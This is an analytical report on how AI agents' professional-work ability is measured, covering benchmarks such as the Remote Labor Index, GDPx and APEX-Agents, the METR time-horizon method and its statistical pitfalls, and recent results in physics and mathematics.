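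Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Safety filters lower some of these scores because they sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task counts as a failure. This scoring is fair for measuring what a customer can get from the product, but it understates the ability of the affected models, so SemiAnalysis also publishes a ranking without those three fields.

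### Office work in APEX-Agents

Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, released a narrower test called *APEX-Agents* in January 2026. It covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks, which take a person about two hours on average. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder it works in also contains files about another client and about privacy laws outside Europe. Office workers often have to find the right document among many irrelevant ones, which neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests.

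In APEX-Agents, an AI model checks each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. This should be more reliable than the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index, which rated work far too highly, because about 90% of the answers in APEX-Agents are text, and a model can check a stated fact much more reliably than it can inspect a 3D design.

At launch, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 24.0%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. These scores are for version 1.1 of the test, so part of the rise may come from changes to the tasks. Another reason for caution is that Mercor benefits when a test reveals a weakness that developers can reduce by buying more data. A model trained on similar tasks could also improve faster on the test than in a real law firm.

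### How the fields compare

There is less evidence about individual fields than the overall scores suggest. In the Remote Labor Index, agents in 2025 succeeded mainly at editing sound, generating images for logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts. They often failed in architecture and game development, where they had to look at their work or try it out to find mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found better floor plans and smoother animations in 2026, but judged that a client would still reject Fable 5's versions of the ring, the advertisement and the bathroom.

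In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were strongest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, averaging roughly 55% to 85% counting partial credit. They scored about 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. On GDPx, almost every model scored zero in finance and law at launch. The leading model also varied by field. Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; GPT-6 Astra at AI research and materials science; and Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software engineering.

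Results from the first two tests loosely agree that AI is further ahead in work it can do by writing text or code. They differ on law and finance, which rank in the middle in Agents' Last Exam and at the bottom in GDPx. Other tests do not settle which of these two fields is ahead. The best scores on Snorkel AI's own tests are much higher in law (46.0%) than in finance (25.1%), but those on Scale Labs' tests are close, at 61.6% and 59.5%. On tasks from another source, the two fields tie at zero.

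Small samples make this worse. The revised public set of Agents' Last Exam has 19 tasks in business and finance but only two each in law and education, and the launch set was not much larger overall. GDPx has about 19 tasks per field. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies, had similar strengths and weaknesses in Agents' Last Exam. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because AI developers train their models more on fields close to programming. The similarity could also come from the test itself, since both models took the same one. If its education tasks are harder than its mathematics tasks, both models would do worse in education even if they were equally able in the two fields.

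### Why the scores are so far apart

The same model can look close to professional standard on one test and far below it on another. Claude Opus 5.5 has taken all four acceptance tests.

| Test | How an output passes | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People judge that a client would accept it | 2.5% | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Agents' Last Exam (original tasks) | It gets full credit, mostly from code checks | 24.0% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
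| GDPx | Depends on the field; all-or-nothing in law and finance | 12.0% | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| APEX-Agents | An AI judge checks it for required facts | 24.0% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

One reason for the differences is that some tests require a whole project and others a single deliverable. A typical GDPval task requires a document or a spreadsheet. One project in the Remote Labor Index requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. A client who receives four good animations and a broken one will probably send the work back. The number of parts seems to matter more than the hours a person would need. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

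All-or-nothing scoring makes the effect of many parts much larger. Suppose that a project has ten parts, that AI does each one correctly 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Suppose each project has ten parts, and it passes only if all ten are correct. An AI that gets each part right 90% of the time, with independent errors, passes about 35% of the projects. At 95% per part it passes 60%, and at 99% it passes 90%, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap in ability. The pass rate would be higher if the mistakes were concentrated in a few projects, for instance because the AI misread those briefs and did everything else perfectly. Agents' Last Exam also shows a large gap between partial credit and passing. On its easiest tier, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7% with partial credit but passed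 38.1% of the tasks.

If a project passes only when every part is correct, AI will pass fewer projects in fields where projects have more parts, even if it is equally good at the individual parts. Suppose projects have three parts in one field and twenty in another. If AI gets each part right 90% of the time, it passes 73% of projects in the first field and 12% in the second. At 99% per part, it passes 97% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 61 points to 15. Expert level on such a test can also be well below 100%, because professionals make mistakes too. A professional who got each part right 98% of the time would pass only 82% of ten-part projects.

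Differences in tools and file types are a more likely explanation for the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index than all-or-nothing scoring. GDPval mostly requires ordinary office files. The Remote Labor Index requires designs, sound and video, and its agents run on Linux, where Photoshop and some other programs freelancers use are not available. All-or-nothing scoring explains little of the gap because in both benchmarks, people compare the AI's work as a whole with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good.

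The pass rate also depends on the harness. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding tool. But a better harness would not prevent every failure. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often lacked specialist knowledge and improvised a script where a professional would have used the proper software.

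Some test makers also choose tasks because models fail them. According to Kan and colleagues, GDPx tasks had to be hard enough that the best models solved them less than 20% of the time. Mercor used AI models to help make its tasks harder. Such tests stay useful longer because models take more time to reach the top score, but the scores do not estimate the share of an occupation's work that AI can do. Suppose AI can do 90 out of 100 tasks at a law firm and 50 out of 100 at an accounting firm. A tester who keeps only the failures will have ten legal tasks and fifty accounting tasks, and AI will score zero on both sets even though it can do a much larger share of the law firm's tasks.

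Keeping only the tasks that a model fails can also exaggerate later progress. A model's success on a task often varies from one attempt to the next, so some of those failures are bad luck. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks and the tester keeps the 50 or so that it fails, it will pass about half of those on a second attempt without having improved.

The Remote Labor Index has less of this problem. It did not use AI failure as a criterion for choosing projects, and their average human working time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Its 21.25% is so better evidence than GDPx's 19.3% of a real gap between AI and professionals, at least in the multimedia work that makes up much of the test.

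## Measuring ability by how long a task takes a person

Because pass rates depend on how hard the tasks are, METR measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Horizons are in units of time, so researchers can compare a model that manages only ten-second tasks with one that manages ten-hour tasks. On an ordinary benchmark, the weaker model would probably score close to zero or the stronger one close to 100%. Researchers can also use time horizons in any field where they can time people's work.

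The horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. An AI agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. In a long task, as METR uses the term, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

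### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to make a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

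For most of the tasks longer than a minute, the team hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. On these longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The team discarded the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The team estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

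The tasks from RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, needed a different rule because people tried to get the highest score they could in a fixed time. The team set each task's length at eight hours. An AI agent succeeded if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

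### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts the same as going from four hours to eight, because both are doublings.

METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

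p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The slope measures how strongly the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that best match its record of successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, so a model cannot gain much from being good at a dozen versions of one puzzle.

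Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. On a 100-minute task, h/t is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. A 200-minute task is one doubling longer, so

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.35.

A 25-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.77.

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
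|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 50 minutes | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 400 minutes | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 100 minutes, or about 20 minutes. If the slope were 1.2 instead, the 80% horizon would be about 45 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how long a task people can safely give them.

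At 99% success, the horizon in this example would be 30 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

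A 50% success rate can mean that a model always succeeds at half of the tasks, or that it succeeds half of the time at each one. Actual results fall between the two. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first third could rely on GPT-5 for them, but the horizon does not show which tasks those are.

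The method works only where human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. In the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on projects that take people longer. A curve fitted to those results would be nearly flat, so the horizon would be close to meaningless. The same problem can arise within software. According to METR's January note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work. Price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and the note's author still did not know why the correlation was missing.

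### The software results in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes (59 minutes in their more detailed results). Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.7 per doubling of task length. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate barely changed the doubling time.

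In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the time horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old tasks. Horizons grew about sevenfold a year by the new estimate and between four- and fivefold by the old one.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
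|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Both columns cover the same models, so the faster growth for these five comes from the change in measurement. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but the revision shows that even reasonable choices about which tasks to include can change a doubling time by a fifth.

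The most recent figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. With longer tasks in the set, horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, and the longest are close to a working week. Models are weaker on the update's tests of judgement than at coding.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that much too low and guessed over 100 hours. The November result lies between the two. Kwa and colleagues, extending the seven-month trend, had expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching 167 hours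 from 40 takes about two doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling a model would get there around the middle of 2027.

That date assumes that growth stays exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different models of progress to METR's January data. The models fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. If AI ever matches experts at tasks of every length, its horizon would be infinite, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point before then. The existing data cannot show when that would begin.

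### Too few very long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time. By early 2026, METR was running out of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra reports that the set contained only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR later warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

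When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the test, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A steep logistic curve gives almost no chance of failure on a very easy task. If a model occasionally fails a one-minute task, the fitted curve has to be shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A penalty in METR's original fitting procedure had also made the curves too shallow. When METR removed it in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

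A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from RE-Bench, where it did far better than its predecessor. Those high scores are probably genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

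The November tasks extend the test, but it is unclear whether a horizon remains useful for work lasting weeks. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. But several people can often build separate parts of a month-long project at the same time, so the project may amount to a collection of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others.

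Cotra doubts that dividing a long project this way would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the work that people cannot do in parallel.

### People with little prior context

Unlike most professional work, METR's tasks are self-contained, so neither the person nor the AI needs to know a company's history or the quirks of its software. To see how much this context matters, Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and the staff who maintained METR's own software on five real problems from that software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI models succeeded about as often as their time horizons predicted when task length was measured by the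 contractors' times, but less often than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' times.

A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer about 30 to 90 minutes. An eight-hour horizon means that AI succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a capable newcomer a day, not that it can replace a day's work by someone who knows the project. Five problems are too few to give a precise ratio, but even the low end of the range is much larger than most of the statistical errors in METR's estimates.

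Skill has a similar effect. METR wrote in its January note that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it hired. Using their times would shorten the measured length of every task and lower every horizon. But METR's professionals were probably more skilled than average software engineers, whose times would give longer horizons. A win rate on GDPval similarly depends on who wrote the professional deliverables.

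### Uncertain and guessed times

People differ widely in how long they take to do the same task. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where researchers guessed the length, 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four, so a task guessed to take eight hours could easily take two.

Human times are most often guesses for the long tasks, which matter most for the best models. In the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the much longer tasks added in November also have estimated human times. Relying on estimates is understandable, since timing several people on a week-long task would take several weeks of skilled work, and some of them would fail.

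Random errors in the recorded times make the horizons of the best models too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, much as the highest scores in an exam include more than their share of lucky guesses. METR tried to correct for the bias by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25 to 40%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%.

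METR also discards failed attempts, which has the opposite effect and makes its estimates of task length shorter. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, METR records three hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task would take a typical professional longer. METR left out the failures because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Including them would lengthen the estimates and raise the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also lengthen the estimates, by about 25%.

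### Tasks that resemble training

AI developers train models by rewarding attempts at problems that a program marks as correct. METR also uses programs to mark its tasks. Such tasks could also be used for training, so it is hard, according to METR's January note, to write gradable tasks that do not overstate how well models perform in ordinary work. Practice on similar tasks alone could raise a model's horizon.

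Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make a task "messy," such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations and coordination in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But success rates had improved about equally fast on the messier and less messy tasks, rising by 40 percentage points in both groups on tasks shorter than an hour.

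That is good evidence against the idea that progress occurred only on unusually tidy tasks, though it cannot show what happens on work messier than anything in the set. A critic on Transformer, a publication about AI, also objects to using other benchmarks to confirm METR's trend. Many of those benchmarks rely on guesses about how long tasks take people, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. If the same errors affect every test, agreement between the tests adds little evidence for the trend.

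### Why doubling times are more reliable than horizons

Most of these errors affect the level much more than the rate of progress. If every task really takes half as long as METR recorded, every model's measured horizon is twice as long as it should be. Correcting the error would move all the points on a logarithmic graph down by the same distance, so the slope of the line through them and the doubling time would stay the same.

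In November 2026, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor tested how far this holds for METR's data. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated the human times as uncertain and recalculated the horizons and doubling times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

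A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts far more. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

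Researchers can compare how quickly AI's horizon grows in different fields even when they cannot find equally skilled people to time the tasks in each. Suppose that horizons in software and law both double every four months, but the people who timed the legal tasks took 2.3 times as long as people as skilled as the software timers would have. The tester would overstate AI's horizon in law relative to software, and would conclude that law reached any given horizon about five months earlier than it did. The measured doubling time would still be four months in both fields.

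The protection fails when the error depends on the task's length. This happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the faults in SWE-bench, for which annotators had guessed how long each repair would take. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The annotators had underestimated the time for the easiest repairs most, which made the horizons of weak models too short and the growth from weak to strong models look too fast.

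ErnestScribbler describes another possible error of this kind, which the available data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too low, and progress would be even faster than METR reports.

Errors in recorded task times distort the measured doubling time less when the tasks cover a wide range of lengths. For example, the recorded times might be correct for the shortest tasks but increasingly too long for longer ones, reaching twice the true time at the top of the range. If models progress from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes, they gain ten doublings but appear to gain eleven, so the measured doubling time is about 9% too short. If they progress only from 10 minutes to 160 minutes, they gain four doublings but appear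 to gain five, so it is 20% too short. METR's software tasks range from seconds to many hours. In a field with a much narrower range, the same timing errors could create a false difference between its measured rate of progress and that of software.

Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. It found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

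Some of the rapid growth from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of about an hour may come from crossing this easy stretch, but that cannot explain the growth since then. The best horizon rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. If other fields have a similar easy stretch, a field whose horizon is now a few minutes could appear to be catching up with software and then slow down once its horizon passes half an hour.

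## Estimating time horizons in science, mathematics, computer use and driving

METR's software results do not show whether AI's time horizon grows as fast in other fields. Repeating the experiment in each field would mean hiring specialists to do hundreds of timed tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, instead takes the cheaper approach of using nine existing benchmarks for which the researchers could estimate how long the tasks take people and many models' scores were already public.

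### Finding a horizon from published scores

METR used the same logistic curve as for software, with a correction for guessing. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing is still right a quarter of the time. If c is the chance of guessing correctly and p is the chance of success from the logistic curve, the usual correction gives the chance of a right answer as

c + (1 − c) × p.

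At the time horizon, p is 0.5, so a model should get 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of four-option questions right. Using the task length at which the score falls to 50% would ignore guessing and overestimate the horizon. METR set c, the chance of guessing correctly, to zero for questions without options, except those from the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, for which it used 1/1000.

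Where METR had results for each question, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions, it used maximum likelihood estimation to find the horizon and slope that make the observed scores most probable. Roughly, the overall score determines the horizon, and the drop from easy to hard questions determines the slope. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, so how long a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for models.

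Other benchmarks had only one overall score per model. Many combinations of horizon and slope produce the same overall score, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve's average over the benchmark's task lengths matched the model's score.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 8 minutes whatever the slope. A model that scores 80% has a horizon of about 55 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but only 32 minutes if the slope is 1.2. The method therefore works best for scores near 50%, because the assumed slope matters more as scores approach 0 or 100%.

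METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it had already estimated horizons. The new estimates were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and made progress look faster than it was.

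### Where the human times came from

| Benchmark | Type of task | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Annotators' guesses for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | One researcher's typical times: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One researcher's attempts at 28 problems |
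| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A three-hour exam divided among 15 questions |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving | Distance between interventions, at assumed speeds |

Several of these sources are weak. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, supplied the times for both MATH and LiveCodeBench. He timed himself on the mathematics problems and got 24 of the 28 right. For the programming problems, he used his typical times from practising for job interviews.

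METR also increased some task times to account for people who fail. If a task takes 10 minutes and half of people fail it, one success takes two attempts on average, so the task counts as 20 minutes. On OSWorld, people succeeded 72.36% of the time, and dividing by that rate makes each task's estimated time 38% longer.

This correction has a much larger effect on the AIME. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives the longest about 24 of the exam's 180 minutes. It also assumed that a strong contestant has a 10% chance of solving the last question. Dividing 24 minutes by 0.10 makes that question a four-hour task. If the chance were 20%, it would be a two-hour task, so the horizon of a model that solves the hardest questions depends heavily on METR's guess about the contestant's chance.

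METR did not lengthen the times for its own software tasks, so software horizons may look too short compared with those in contest mathematics and computer use.

### Results in July 2025

| Field | Benchmarks | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's tasks | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
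| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the fields above |
| Self-driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Measured in driving time | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | Video-MME | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Models had similar horizons in science questions and contest mathematics to those in software, and these horizons were growing about as fast or faster. On the Mock AIME they doubled about every three months. Horizons in computer use were much shorter, at a few minutes at most, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving system grew much more slowly, doubling every 20 months. That is about 1.5-fold growth a year, compared with eightfold for a horizon that doubles every four months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

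As with software, the growth rates of the time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR describes each benchmark's result as fairly noisy and relies on the agreement between benchmarks. The horizons depend directly on human completion times, which were sometimes one person's guess, and many horizons are longer than the longest tasks in the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did about as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably.

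The study also covers a small part of human work. METR notes that these benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Only OSWorld and WebArena were clear examples of short horizons, and two benchmarks are too few to show whether fields that start behind tend to catch up.

### Why video length and freelance prices failed

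The method seems poorly suited to video benchmarks because a video's length, though known exactly, hardly affects how well models do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of Video-MME questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of 1 and 45 minutes for these groups, the slope is about 0.15 per doubling of length, well below METR's cutoff of 0.25. Extending the trend would put the model's horizon above 1,000 minutes, although the longest videos last an hour.

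One possible explanation is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which labels the parts of each video needed to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

METR suspects that questions about longer videos do not require more steps of reasoning. A question may refer to two or three moments, whether the video lasts five minutes or fifty. A person can also skip to the right place, so video length is a poor estimate of human working time. The failure of video length to track difficulty therefore does not show that human working time is a bad measure of difficulty in this field.

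METR rejected the price of freelance jobs on SWE-Lancer because it, too, failed to predict a model's success. Prices may reflect a client's budget or urgency as well as the amount of work. For such benchmarks METR recommends reporting the plain success rate or, for SWE-Lancer, the share of the money a model would have earned.

### Science since 2025

The science questions that METR used have become too easy for AI models. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and a score that close to the maximum can't give a usable time horizon.

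*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) set a much harder test, with 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Most problems involve applying known techniques to a new case, like work a supervisor might give a starting graduate student. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would take considerably longer. The answers are numbers that a model could not easily guess. The team didn't discard problems just because AI could solve them, so the scores are better evidence about this kind of work than scores on tests made up of problems that models had failed.

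With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The graders first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions. Without web access, both models solved 46, so they evidently retain much of the physics literature. Each model had one run, and a difference of three problems could easily be luck.

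The horizon in this kind of physics is now much longer than the 50 to 200 minutes that METR found for science questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model that anyone can download, solved 54% of the problems. A model that succeeds about half of the time has a horizon close to the typical task length, which here is up to a day of expert work. Astra's horizon must be longer, but we can't tell how much longer from a score of 98%. Part of the increase since 2025 comes from the change of test, because GPQA's questions were too short to measure a horizon of a day.

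A second physics benchmark gives lower scores. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to reproduce derivations from published papers and to work out what would follow if the theory's conditions changed. The models completed 49 to 68% of the reproduction problems and 19 to 74% of those with changed conditions. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the problems with changed conditions, but conceptual errors and gaps in the argument remained. The graders followed a detailed rubric for each part of a problem, whereas Chandra and colleagues checked only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through an incomplete argument, so some of the difference in scores may come from the grading.

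Neither test covers all of a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues say that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question and turned it into a solvable problem. In their experience, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and the problems they propose often concern uninteresting details. The team had no measurements to support this. They also wrote that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that these models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Solving an open problem requires more than adapting a published calculation, though people may still have chosen these two problems.

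### Mathematics since 2025

AI performance has improved most in mathematics since METR's study, which used contest problems for school students. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers.

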